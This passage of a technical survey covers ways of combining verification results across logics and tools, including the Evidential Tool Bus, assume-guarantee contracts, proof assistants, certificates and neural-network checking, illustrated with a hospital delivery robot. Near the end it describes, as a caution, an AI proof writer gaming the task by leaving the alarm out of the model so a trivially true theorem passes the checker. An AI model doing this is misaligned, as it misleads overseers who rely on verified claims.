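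As Teuber and colleagues point out, somebody typically has to rebuild the semantics of each language inside the framework first. This took considerable effort for programs with continuous motion. Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic instead accepts theorems from KeY and KeYmaera X without changing either tool. This saves work, but the combined result then depends on both tools being sound. Rebuilding a language's semantics inside Isabelle lets Isabelle check the reasoning about that language too.

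### The labour of proving each link

The obvious objection to keeping many logics is the number of translations that must be proved. Connecting every pair in both directions takes 12 translations for four logics and 90 for ten.

Chaining reduces the number of translations needed, because Hets can go from one logic to another through a third. Mossakowski and colleagues add that implementing a translation is "at least an order of magnitude simpler" than integrating a new prover, and that users can choose between several translations of the same logic. However, this comparison doesn't include the work of proving a translation correct. Hets treated all its comorphisms as having model expansion, without proof. The false result about recordings that end arose because a translation lacked this property. By 2007, work had begun on specifying the comorphisms in Twelf, another proof system, so that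 people could prove them correct.

Teuber and colleagues have a better answer, because their general theorems apply to every pair of dynamic theories. Someone has to prove once for each logic that it meets the theorems' conditions, so ten logics need ten proofs. Every pair also needs its own connecting formulas. If the hospital's engineers wrote formulas that treated a Java distance in centimetres as a distance in metres, the rules would still be sound and the proof correct, but the proof would describe a different robot from the real one. The theorems of Franceschet and colleagues are general in the same way, and only the interface between the checkers has to be programmed, but they apply only to systems that divide into suitable parts.

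These answers work well for program logics and ordinary temporal logics, but rewards still need work, as the finance office's budget shows. If the office's logic and the target logic count stuck runs by different rules, the budget can be met in one and broken in the other. The obvious translation then violates the satisfaction condition, so nobody can prove it correct. The translator would have to express the budget differently, for instance as a limit on total energy over the whole run.

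Links also need maintenance. After a change like PRISM's switch from all states to the initial state, somebody has to recheck every link to the tool, even if the robot and the requirements haven't changed.

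## Keeping the tools separate and combining their claims

The hospital could avoid maintaining translations between logics by leaving every requirement in its own logic, running each tool as its makers intended, and combining only the tools' conclusions. Rushby (2006) proposed a system for doing this, the Evidential Tool Bus, in *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification*. He had direct experience of the alternative from the verification tools at SRI International, where he worked.

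### Why integrated tools fall behind

Until the 1990s, people verified most substantial systems with interactive theorem provers, which check a proof while a person guides it. Automatic methods such as model checking then took over more and more of the work. The makers of theorem provers could build these methods into their own tools, but Rushby considers such integrations only modestly successful.

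The prover PVS contains a model checker that provides no counterexamples. PVS accepts only a truth value or a list of remaining subgoals from its components, so it cannot use a run that breaks a formula. If the robot failed the nurses' rule in PVS, the nurses would learn that it failed but not how. Specialists also keep improving standalone model checkers, and built-in versions usually lag behind.

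Newer tools also find useful results that they don't output. BLAST, a verifier for C programs, discovers invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a program's execution. People who use theorem provers spend a lot of effort finding invariants, but BLAST normally doesn't output the ones it finds. Rushby calls this a "market failure". Developers don't offer their techniques as separate components because existing tools, each built around a single technique, couldn't use them.

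### Judgments on a shared board

On the Evidential Tool Bus, tools exchange judgments of the form

T ⊢ E : A,

which means that tool T offers evidence E for assertion A. For the nurses, T could be the model checker NuSMV and A the assertion that every run of model M1 satisfies G (alarm → X stopped). E may be empty, because tools produce evidence only on request.

A user of the bus posts an assertion with a gap in it, such as "?m is a simplified version of model M", and any tool that can fill the gap may do so. Several tools may answer, and each answer carries the name of the tool that produced it. Developers can add a new tool without changing the others. Rushby intended the bus for analyses with up to a few thousand exchanges between tools. A modern constraint solver may need billions of exchanges between its parts, so it has to remain a single component.

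Rushby deliberately left the form of the evidence open. A tool's reputation may be enough for some purposes, while others may require agreement between two different tools, successful tests or a proof that somebody can check independently. A team could use its fastest tools while exploring a design and switch to slower, more trustworthy ones for certification. The fast tools can also pass hints to the trusted ones, and a bad hint would at worst slow them down. For example, a fast solver might report which variables it split on first, so that a simple, trusted solver finishes in reasonable time.

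The proposal still needs a common language for describing what each tool has shown. Rushby suggested logic for this, with higher-order logic as a candidate for the most general level. But the hospital would need this language only for statements such as "this formula holds in this model under every environment strategy", and wouldn't have to translate the formula itself or recompute the result.

### Claims, rules and evidence in Datalog

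SRI later built the bus around Datalog, a simple logic language that originated in databases. Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014), in *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*, explain that Datalog serves both to define workflows and to represent the resulting arguments. A Datalog rule has a conclusion, the symbol ":-" (read as "if") and a list of premises. Rushby, in *Evidential Tool Bus*, gives an example that amounts to this:

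```
proved(Property, File, Module) :-
    written_in_sal(File),
    model_checker_confirms(Property, File),
    cannot_deadlock(Module, File).
```

SAL is another SRI verification system. Capitalised names are variables, and the commas between premises mean "and". The rule lets the bus count a property as proved if the file is a SAL file, the model checker confirms the property for it, and a further check finds that the module cannot deadlock. When the bus needs the second premise, it calls the model checker. The bus then links the claims into a proof of the conclusion.

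A variable must have the same value everywhere in a rule. "File" appears in all three premises, so nobody can accidentally combine a property of one file with a deadlock check of another. The hospital could use the same mechanism to make sure two verdicts are about the same model.

### A rule for the robot

Let P be the robot's policy and W the hospital corridor. The nurses' checker uses model M1, the insurer and the finance office share model M2, and the safety engineer uses M3. Each verdict also comes with its assumptions, A1 to A4. The hospital could then write:

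```
meets_all(P, W) :-
    ltl_check(M1, nurses_rule, every_run, A1),
    pctl_check(M2, insurer_limits, every_strategy, A2),
    reward_check(M2, energy_budget, every_strategy, A3),
    stl_proof(M3, distance_rule, every_input, A4),
    describes(M1, P, W),
    describes(M2, P, W),
    describes(M3, P, W),
    terms_agreed(M1, M2, M3),
    assumptions_hold(A1, A2, A3, A4, W).
```

The tools can supply the first four premises. PRISM would reject the second because the robot misses both of the insurer's limits, so the bus would not derive the joint claim. The fourth premise requires a proof, so a search that found no violation would not satisfy it.

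The remaining premises require human judgment. Somebody has to argue that each model describes this policy in this corridor, and that "contact" and "stopped" mean what the parties think they mean. A solver can check whether assumptions A1 to A4 contradict one another, but not whether staff will behave as those assumptions describe. The finance office must also choose a rule for counting the energy used by a robot that gets stuck.

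The bus can store these judgments alongside the tools' results. Rushby allows human-guided components, and a signed statement from the engineer who built M2 could serve as evidence. An auditor would then see that the joint claim depends on that engineer's opinion as well as on PRISM.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries already use assurance cases, which can include both kinds of evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims and support these with evidence such as proofs, test reports and expert reviews. They should also explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. For the hospital, the main claim would be "the robot meets all four requirements", and the engineer's reasons for trusting M2 would have their own branch,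 perhaps with recordings from the corridor as evidence.

In *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Shankar says that the evidence should be reproducible and that the argument should make possible flaws stand out. Reproducibility matters because systems change. After an update to the robot's software, the hospital needs to know which claims depended on the old version and rerun the checks behind them.

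SRI developed the second version of the bus, ETB2, with the German research institute fortiss for such continuous work by several organisations. fortiss' *A Tool Support for Continuous Assurance Case Creation* describes a query processor with separate databases of tools, workflows, remote servers and established claims, and a tamper-proof store for evidence. The insurer could run its tool on its own server and send the hospital a claim with the supporting evidence.

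*Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates ETB2 on an industrial avionics workflow. A method called Design for Certification guided the production of evidence. The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit organised the evidence as data with defined meanings, and assurance-case tools built the argument from it. The demonstration suggests that a bus can connect tools from several companies. Whether an argument built this way is sound still depends on its rules and on the premises that people supply.

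### A Mars rover and four kinds of check

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, show how much separate verdicts can leave uncovered. They added a software agent to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover to decide where it goes. The rover patrols three waypoints, A, B and C, and should skip any with high radiation. It shouldn't open its arm or mast in strong wind.

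No single tool suited the whole system, so the team used four.

| Part of the system | Tool | One property checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | If the agent orders a move to A, it eventually believes that it is at A |
| The interface between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent selects no actions unless the wheels, arm and mast are all ready |
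| Messages to the arm, mast and wheels | FDR4, a model checker for the process language CSP | If the arm's client program sends a goal, it eventually receives a result |
| Readings during operation | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | Wind speed and radiation are positive, and if both are below 5, the environment counts as "fine" |

Suppose mission control wants to conclude that a rover ordered to A will get there. AJPF shows only that the agent will believe it has arrived. FDR4 shows that a result comes back, but the result might report a failure. To complete the argument, somebody would have to show that the agent forms the belief only after a successful result, and that a successful result means the rover is at A. Cardoso and colleagues left the task of linking their results for future work.

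### Monitors as checks on assumptions

The Dafny proof assumes that wind and radiation readings fall within certain ranges, but Dafny cannot check whether the real readings will. Unlike the other three tools, the monitor checks this while the rover operates.

The hospital could do the same with its assumptions about staff. If the contact verdict holds only while people stay at least a metre from the robot, a monitor can track the distance and raise an alarm when somebody comes closer. From then on, the hospital knows that the verdict no longer applies.

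However, monitors observe only the current run, and they may report a broken assumption too late to prevent harm. They also can't refute the assumption that somebody will eventually move a bed out of the robot's way, because it is a liveness property. With a five-minute deadline, a monitor could report a violation if nobody had moved the bed in time.

Machine-learning components make monitoring harder. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, examined a car that checks its driver for drowsiness and can take over in an emergency. Competing companies may supply its parts without revealing how they work, so Burgio and colleagues propose that each supplier state what its part assumes and guarantees, and that monitors check both. But a drowsiness detector reports only a degree of confidence, so a monitor that treats this output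 as true or false may be wrong.

### Contracts between components

Several members of the rover team soon began to work on the missing links. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, gave each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its input and guarantees about its output. They wrote the contracts in first-order logic. With A₁ and G₁ for the first component's assumption and guarantee, and A₂ and G₂ for the second's, their basic rule is:

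- if A₁ holds, G₁ eventually holds;
- if A₂ holds, G₂ eventually holds;
- the first component's output is the second's input, and G₁ implies A₂;
- therefore, if A₁ holds, G₂ eventually holds.

In their example, an obstacle detector sends its results to a planner, which sends possible routes to an agent. Applying the rule twice shows that valid camera input eventually leads the agent to choose the shortest route. The planner and agent had formal proofs, but the detector might contain a learned component that would need testing instead. The conclusion is worded the same either way, so anyone relying on it must still look up what kind of evidence supports each contract.

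In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues extended the method to components with several inputs or outputs and wrote a tool that turns contracts into monitors. In a version revised in August 2026, they applied the method to a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They used code review for localisation, simulation for navigation, AJPF for the agent and a handwritten proof for the radiation sensor.

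The contracts show which results must fit together, but the link between a contract and the tool that checks it is informal. This caused a problem with the agent, whose contract requires it to inspect each waypoint it reaches. In AJPF, the "inspect" action carried no waypoint number, so an agent could skip waypoint 4, inspect waypoint 5 and still satisfy the property for waypoint 4. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and checked a second version based on the agent's beliefs. A bus would have accepted the first result as evidence for the contract unless somebody had compared the two formulas.

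The navigation contract covers every arrival, but the simulation results support only a weaker claim about typical trips. In 47 simulated trips, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average, which Luckcuck and colleagues accepted because it was within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set. However, the worst trip ended 43 centimetres away.

Contracts make it easier to replace a component. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent and verified it with Dafny, while the other components' contracts stayed the same. But the new agent issues no commands until the wheels are ready, a condition that isn't in the original contract. It can therefore replace the old agent only if the wheels do become ready, and the joint argument needs this as an extra premise.

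Their monitors check guarantees but not assumptions, which keeps the extra computation small. If one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, checking both would be redundant. But no component's guarantee implies the assumptions about the surroundings, and when a guarantee fails, the monitor's output doesn't show whether the component or its surroundings caused the failure. The hospital would need separate monitors for its assumptions about staff.

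A joint claim derived from contracts may also differ from the one people need. For another rover, an earlier method started from the requirement that the battery never run out and showed that the components' contracts implied it. The new rules led only to the conclusion that the rover recharges fully when required. The hospital's parties have already fixed their requirements, so the hospital should start from those and check whether the contracts imply them.

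### Proofs, simulations and STL monitors together

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, which brings more of these methods into one workflow. It checks a robot design in three ways. Formal tools, including UPPAAL for timed systems, PRISM for probabilities and the proof assistant Lean, give exact verdicts about models. Simulations estimate how often the design fails. Monitors, typically written in STL, check the deployed robot. All three use a shared description of the system in SysML, a standard modelling language for engineers, and a design must pass all three.

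In one test, an optimisation program planned routes for three robots so that each would satisfy an STL requirement. VERITAS then calculated the robustness of the routes the robots followed in simulation. Robots 1 and 3 scored 0.199 and 0.999, but robot 2 scored −0.04, a slight violation. The plan had met the requirement in a simplified mathematical model, so checking only the plan would have missed this violation.

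Passing all three checks is better evidence than passing one, but the checks cover different things. A proof covers every run of a model, simulations cover a sample of runs, and a monitor covers the run in progress. The shared SysML description helps keep names and requirements consistent, but it doesn't by itself show that the model in the proof behaves like the robot in the simulation.

### When each guarantee depends on the other

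Contracts become risky when two components rely on each other. Suppose the hospital also has a bed-moving robot, and the two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each robot's contract guarantees that it will eventually move on if the other eventually gets out of the way. Both contracts can hold even if neither robot ever moves.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) analyses the problem with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The paper considers two pairs of guarantees for these programs.

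- The first program keeps c at 0 forever if d stays at 0 forever, and the second keeps d at 0 forever if c does.
- The first program makes c equal 1 eventually if d eventually equals 1, and the second does the same for d if c eventually equals 1.

The programs meet all four guarantees. When they run together, both variables stay at 0, so the joint claim "c and d are always 0" is true. The joint claim "c and d eventually equal 1" is false, although the reasoning for it looks the same.

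Plain "if ... then" statements are too weak to justify even the true claim. "If c stays at 0, so does d" and "if d stays at 0, so does c" are both true of a run in which c and d change to 1 at the same moment. An implication is true whenever its assumption is false, so two components that both fail can satisfy both implications. Abadi and Lamport wrote specifications as plain implications in earlier work, but came to prefer a stronger form because the plain one allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as its surroundings break the assumption later.

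### Why a guarantee must outlast its assumption

In the stronger form, a component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings keep the assumption. With E for the assumption and M for the guarantee, this means that for every n ≥ 0,

if E holds for the first n states, M holds for the first n + 1 states.

When n is 0, there are no assumptions yet, so the guarantee must hold unconditionally in the first state. The joint claim for the first pair of guarantees then follows step by step.

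1. Both guarantees hold in the first state.
2. Suppose both have held for the first n states. Each program's assumption is the other's guarantee, so both assumptions have held for n states, and both guarantees must hold for n + 1.
3. By induction, neither guarantee is ever broken.

One program would have to break its guarantee first, or both would have to break theirs at once. Either way, a program would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which the stronger form forbids. Abadi and Lamport point out that the stronger form doesn't rule out any real implementation. A component could exploit the weaker form only by predicting that its surroundings would break the assumption.

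The argument works for safety properties because a violation happens at a definite moment. Abadi and Lamport call failures such as never reaching 1 "sins of omission", since they occur at no particular moment. After any number of states with c at 0, c could still become 1, so no finite part of the run breaks the guarantee. The induction shows only that the programs never make success impossible, which is also true of programs that do nothing.

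Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the rule to any number of components. For a system with no outside assumptions, it mainly requires that the safety parts of all the guarantees together imply every component's assumption, and that the full guarantees together imply the joint claim. In practice, the assumptions therefore have to be safety properties, but the guarantees may include liveness. For example, the delivery robot's guarantee may be that it eventually delivers, assuming the bed-moving robot stays on its own side of the corridor. The rule does not justify assuming that the bed-moving robot will eventually move if that guarantee depends on the delivery robot's guarantee.

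The hospital could break the circle by giving one robot priority. If the bed-moving robot always goes first, whatever the other does, the delivery robot can safely rely on it. A deadline also helps, because "moves within 30 seconds" is a safety property. Under the stronger form, each robot must move by the 30-second limit, before it can tell whether the other has met its own deadline. A robot that waits for the other to move first would therefore fail its specification, and the check would reveal the deadlock.

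Later work made the method available in more familiar logics. Jonsson and Tsay expressed such specifications in LTL with past operators, and Tsay added rules that allow liveness properties in assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues instead exclude circular dependencies between contracts. This is a sensible precaution because each of their contracts requires a guarantee to hold "eventually", and a circular dependency between such contracts can leave every component waiting for the others.

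A bus needs the same precaution. Standard Datalog safely derives nothing from two rules whose only premises are each other's conclusions. But one tool may post "the robot moves, assuming that the bed moves" as an established claim, and another may post the reverse. A poorly written rule could combine these claims and conclude that both machines move. To be safe, the rule should also require proof that the assumptions are safety properties and that each guarantee outlasts its assumption.

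### A complete record of a false claim

This exposes a weakness in the whole approach, because a bus applies whatever rules people give it. Suppose an analyst combines the insurer's two limits with this rule:

```
limits_met(M) :- achievable(M, delivery_limit), achievable(M, contact_limit).
```

PRISM correctly confirms both premises for the robot, the first because of strategy A and the second because of strategy B. The bus then records the tool and the evidence for each premise, along with the conclusion that the robot meets both limits. Only the conclusion is inaccurate. Critics can fairly say that the bus has recorded whom the hospital trusted without showing that the conclusion follows.

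Rushby's design partly addresses this problem. The final argument tracks the origin of every assumption and claim, so an auditor can see which rule produced the conclusion and where its premises came from. An informal report might hide the same mistake in a sentence such as "the tools confirmed both limits". The rule is also short enough to inspect, and a reader who knows what "achievable" means may notice that the two premises need not concern the same strategy.

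An analyst could fix that by adding a variable S for the strategy:

```
limits_met(M, S) :- achieves(M, S, delivery_limit), achieves(M, S, contact_limit).
```

Neither A nor B satisfies both premises, so the false conclusion disappears. The hospital would still need a rule that covers every strategy.

Making the rules visible helps only if someone competent examines them, and even experts can overlook mistakes. When Abadi and Lamport submitted their composition theorems, the referees did not read the long proofs. A later referee did, and found three minor errors that were easy to correct.

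The critics are therefore right about what a bus alone can establish, but their objection doesn't count against keeping the tools separate. Rushby allows an independently checkable proof as evidence, and the hospital can demand one for a joining rule as well as for a tool's verdict. The proof of the joining rule is short when the requirements hold under every strategy of the same model. The premises about the corridor and its staff would still need other evidence.

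## Rechecking every result in one proof checker

A stricter position is that the hospital should believe a joint claim only after somebody has restated every result in one logic and one small program has checked every step of the whole argument. The tools keep their own notations and still do the heavy computing, but the hospital no longer has to trust them the way Why3 users trust their provers.

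The small program is usually the kernel of a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions and theorems and build proofs with the computer's help. Most of the work on probabilistic requirements uses Isabelle/HOL, whose host logic is higher-order logic. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) explains why users can rely on a small kernel. The kernel implements the inference rules of the logic, and every theorem has to pass through it. Other tools outside the kernel search for proofs. A bug in one of them may waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects flawed proofs.

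### Two ways to embed a logic

Isabelle's logic has no built-in operator for "with probability at most 0.01", so somebody has to add PCTL to it. One way is to define the formulas as data. Hölzl and Nipkow's *Verifying pCTL Model Checking* defines a PCTL formula as a label, a negation, a conjunction, or a bound on a probability or an expected reward. A truth function then assigns to each formula the set of states where it is true. For "not Φ", these are all the states outside the set for Φ. Logicians call this approach a deep embedding.

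In a shallow embedding, each operator is a definition in the host logic, and there is no data type for formulas. *LeanLTL*, a library for the proof assistant Lean, treats a formula as the set of runs that satisfy it. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) also uses a shallow embedding, for a language of probabilistic programs. It represents probabilities as Isabelle's ordinary real numbers, so Isabelle's existing proof automation worked well on them.

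A deep embedding lets people prove statements about all formulas at once, such as that an algorithm gives the right answer for every PCTL formula. A shallow embedding lets people use any mathematics of the host logic inside a formula. Suppose the distance to a car is a whole number that falls by at least 1 at every step until it reaches 0. The distance must eventually be below 100, but this cannot be derived in plain LTL, which treats "distance below 100" as a basic term with no connection to numbers. In *LeanLTL* the term is a comparison between numbers, so the conclusion can be proved in Lean.

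The two styles also work together. The library defines the formulas of LTL and its finite-run version, LTLf, as data and translates each formula into a set of runs. It includes a proof that each set contains exactly the runs that satisfy the original formula.

### The joint claim as one theorem

Let W be the world model with the robot's policy fixed, and Wσ the Markov chain that results from environment strategy σ. Suppose that each run of W also includes the distance to the nearest person over time. The joint claim is then a single statement. For every σ,

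- every run of Wσ satisfies G (alarm → X stopped),
- Wσ satisfies P≤0.01 (F contact) and P≥0.99 (F delivered),
- the expected energy in Wσ is at most 12, and
- the distance on every run of Wσ satisfies G[0,60] (d > 0.5).

Each party's result becomes a lemma about W, and ordinary logic combines the lemmas. The statement uses one definition of W and one definition of "contact". If a contractor had checked a different model, their lemma would be about that model, and Isabelle would not accept it as a lemma about W without a proof connecting the two models.

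The kernel also checks the joining step. The faulty bus rule that joined two "achievable" verdicts would need a proof before anyone could use it, and nobody can prove it because strategies A and B are a counterexample. For the hospital's robot, one can prove only that the joint claim is false, by showing that the contact probability under A is 0.05.

### LTL in Lean and PCTL in Isabelle

Existing libraries cover parts of this theorem. In *LeanLTL*, a run's length is either a whole number or infinity, so finite recordings and infinite runs have the same type. The main example is a pair of traffic lights at a junction. The developers made assumptions about when the lights switch and how many cars arrive, leave and wait, then proved from them that exactly one light is green at any time and that each light turns green again and again.

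The library does not yet have past-time or time-bounded operators. It also lacks a decision procedure for plain LTL formulas, so someone has to guide proofs that a model checker would find automatically.

Hölzl and Nipkow were the first to formalise probabilistic model checking in a proof assistant. Much of their work went into the mathematics underneath, such as constructing a probability measure on infinite runs. They then defined the usual PCTL algorithm, which has three main parts:

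- For operators with a step limit, it works backwards from the limit one step at a time.
- For unlimited operators, it first searches the graph of possible steps for states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- It finds the remaining probabilities and expected rewards by solving a system of linear equations.

They proved that the algorithm always returns a result and that the result is exactly the set of states where the formula is true. But the algorithm works on mathematical sets, so Isabelle could not turn it directly into a program. It also covers only Markov chains, in which the environment has no choices. If there were only two strategies, the hospital could check the chain for each one, but a realistic model leaves choices open in thousands of states, which gives far too many strategies to check individually. *Markov Models* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025) lists Markov decision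 processes among the models their Isabelle library now supports.

The nurses' logic is in Lean and the insurer's is in Isabelle. Somebody has to rebuild one logic in the other system to get a single theorem. Isabelle is the easier system to rebuild in because it already has a verified translation of LTL into automata.

### Certificates for Markov decision processes

A certificate lets the hospital use a fast, unverified tool and still check its answer. The certificates that Chatterjee and colleagues designed for Markov decision processes consist mainly of one number per state. Suppose a tool reports that the contact probability is at most 0.05 under every strategy. Its certificate assigns 1 to the state "contact", 0 to states from which no contact can follow, and 0.05 to the start.

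For each choice the environment can make, the checker averages the numbers assigned to the next states, weighted by their probabilities. At the start, this gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 for A and 0 for B. Neither exceeds the 0.05 assigned to the start. If the same is true in every other state, a general theorem implies that each number is an upper bound on the true probability. A tool that claimed 0.01 for the start would fail the check, because the average for A is 0.05.

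Lower bounds are harder. Requiring each state's number to be no higher than its lowest average does not prove that the robot delivers with probability at least 0.9 under every strategy. A stuck robot stays stuck, so the average for "stuck" is whatever number the certificate assigns to it. A certificate that assigned 1 to "stuck" would pass and seem to prove that the robot always delivers.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number, a limit on how many steps away delivery can be, whatever the environment chooses. For every choice the environment can make, this distance must be at least one more than the distance of the nearest possible next state. "Stuck" can only be followed by itself, so its distance must be at least one more than itself, which only infinity satisfies. A state with infinite distance must have a probability bound of 0.

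| State | Lower bound on delivery | Distance to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.9 | 1 |
| delivered | 1 | 0 |
| stuck | 0 | infinite |

At the start, the averages are 1 for A and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for B, so the bound of 0.9 passes.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that these certificates are sound, along with similar ones for expected rewards under the rule that a run without a delivery has infinite reward. They used Isabelle to generate an executable checker that calculates with exact fractions. They also extended Storm to produce certificates, and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. With an exact algorithm, producing a certificate typically at most doubled the time of the plain calculation, and the verified check roughly doubled it again. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Beyond ten million states, Storm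 usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. Faster algorithms that round their numbers produced many invalid certificates until the team controlled the direction of rounding.

The same checker can check the nurses' rule. The rule holds if the probability of reaching "broken" in the product of the model and the nurses' automaton is 0 under every strategy. A certificate can prove this by assigning 0 to every reachable state of the product. Somebody would first have to verify the program that builds the product. The program that builds the model from a PRISM or JANI file is also still unverified, so the checker may certify a number for a model that differs from the one in the file.

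### Verifying the tool instead

Kohlen and colleagues verified a model-checking algorithm itself, so its answers need no certificates. The algorithm, interval iteration, starts with a lower and an upper bound on each probability and tightens both until they nearly meet. They proved it correct in Isabelle and refined it step by step into LLVM, a low-level language that compilers use. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors cannot push a bound past the true value.

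They built this code into mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset. On 49 benchmark problems, the verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions. It covers only the probability of reaching a state, and the hospital would still have to trust the parts of mcsta that read and simplify the model.

Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge that certificates let developers keep improving a tool without proving anything new about it. However, the checker has to read the whole model, which may limit its speed. With both methods, the final number comes from a compiled program that runs outside Isabelle's kernel. The hospital therefore relies on the software that generated and compiled that program, as well as on the small kernel.

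### Distances between readings

For the safety engineer, the closest match is *GradSTL*, by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), which formalises STL in Isabelle. They proved that any formula with positive robustness is satisfied and any formula with negative robustness is violated, although a value of exactly 0 could mean either. They then used code that Isabelle generated from their definitions to train a neural network to satisfy STL constraints.

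Their signals are finite lists of readings, and "always" means "at every reading in the time window". A recording with only one reading, 0.8 metres at the start, therefore satisfies the engineer's 60-second rule. Chevallier and colleagues point out that the same motion can satisfy or violate a constraint depending on when it is sampled. The joint theorem also needs a lemma about what happens between readings, such as one that derives a safety margin from a maximum approach speed.

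Verified checkers also exist for the verdicts of runtime monitors. In *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) use an unverified monitor that outputs a proof tree justifying each verdict, and their verified checker accepts or rejects the tree. If a monitor reported that a staff member had come too close to the robot, the hospital could recheck the report without trusting the monitor's code.

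### Rebuilding proofs from outside

Lemmas about arithmetic and logic need a different kind of evidence. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool finds much of it by calling automatic provers. According to *Thor* (2022), Sledgehammer translates the current goal and hundreds of possibly useful facts into a language the provers accept. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer records which facts the prover used and rebuilds the proof in Isabelle's kernel, so neither Sledgehammer nor the outside prover has to be correct. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) explains that Sledgehammer typically discards the structure of the original proof and passes only those facts to one of Isabelle's own proof methods.

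SMT solvers can also supply a detailed proof for Isabelle to replay. For example, a solver could prove that no mixture of A and B meets both of the insurer's limits, and Isabelle would check each step of the arithmetic.

With a common proof format, a proof assistant doesn't need to support each solver's own notation. *Alethe* (2021) presents such a format, modelled on the solvers' standard input language. The proof assistants Isabelle and Coq can both rebuild the Alethe proofs that the solver veriT produces.

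*Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports cases in which a solver found a proof that Isabelle could not reconstruct. The user then has to find another proof, but the failure does not cause Isabelle to accept a false theorem.

### Neural networks and Vehicle

If a neural network controls the robot, proof assistants reach their limits much sooner. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) report in *Vehicle* that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers can handle up to millions of neurons. Their tool, also called Vehicle, connects proof assistants to these verifiers.

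Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and a slightly inaccurate position sensor. The network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, both measured from the centre of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Agda that the car stays on the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres, and the network satisfies one condition. Whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

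|network(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The user writes this condition once. Vehicle turns it into a training objective for the network, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement in Agda. The network works with inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1, so −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375. Without such a tool, people would have to write the condition three times and check by eye whether the versions agree.

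Vehicle does not recheck Marabou's result. Agda takes the network as given and accepts the condition because a stored file records that Marabou confirmed it. The file includes a fingerprint of the network, so the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and for Marabou are correct, but they did not prove this for the translation to Agda. They hope to replace the stored result with a certificate that Agda can check.

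### How AI changes the cost

The traditional objection to this approach is the labour involved. In *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012), the first of two network protocol proofs took a couple of days and about 260 lines, and the second took one person a couple of weeks and about 1,060 lines. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that Isabelle's automation failed on equations with infinite sums or integrals, which required duplicate work. As recently as November 2026, Hartmanns and Modderman, in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, spent most of their proof effort showing that reachability probabilities and expected rewards converge.

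AI systems now do more of this work. *Thor* combined a language model with Sledgehammer in 2022, and the reading list in Ammann's thesis for ARIA includes two AI systems from 2025 for formal mathematics, one of which performs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. Proof checkers suit AI systems well because the kernel rejects a wrong proof regardless of its source, and the system can keep trying until a proof passes.

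Ammann argues that existing proof software, designed for people, would hold AI agents back. ARIA plans a database in which saving a theorem can require a proof. Any stored theorem would then be true if the checker and its axioms are sound. Many agents could work on different parts of a proof in parallel and add facts without rechecking everything else. The database would store certificates next to the models they describe and return counterexamples when certificates fail. If the hospital updated W, its old lemmas would remain true of the old version, but the joint claim about the new version would need a new proof.

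Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI to change this. For the hospital, AI is likely to save the most effort on the lemmas that connect results, such as the one about distances between readings. These take skill and patience but little computing. For a model with a million states, a certificate from Storm will probably still take less computing than a proof that an AI system writes line by line.

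The work of reading the definitions does not shrink in the same way. An AI system that writes both the definitions and the proof can make its task easier by leaving the alarm out of W. The nurses' rule is then true of any robot, and the kernel would accept the proof. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their assumptions as proof search scales up.

### Results without a proof

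Some verifiers produce no certificate. The hospital can then look for another tool that does, have the verifier itself verified, or accept its answer as an assumption of the theorem. Hölzl and Nipkow expected users to do the last of these for large models, trusting an outside model checker as an "oracle". Accepting an answer this way makes the theorem weaker but still useful, because its list of assumptions shows exactly which answers nobody has rechecked.

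A falsifier's failure to find a violation is a different case, since there may be no proof to find.

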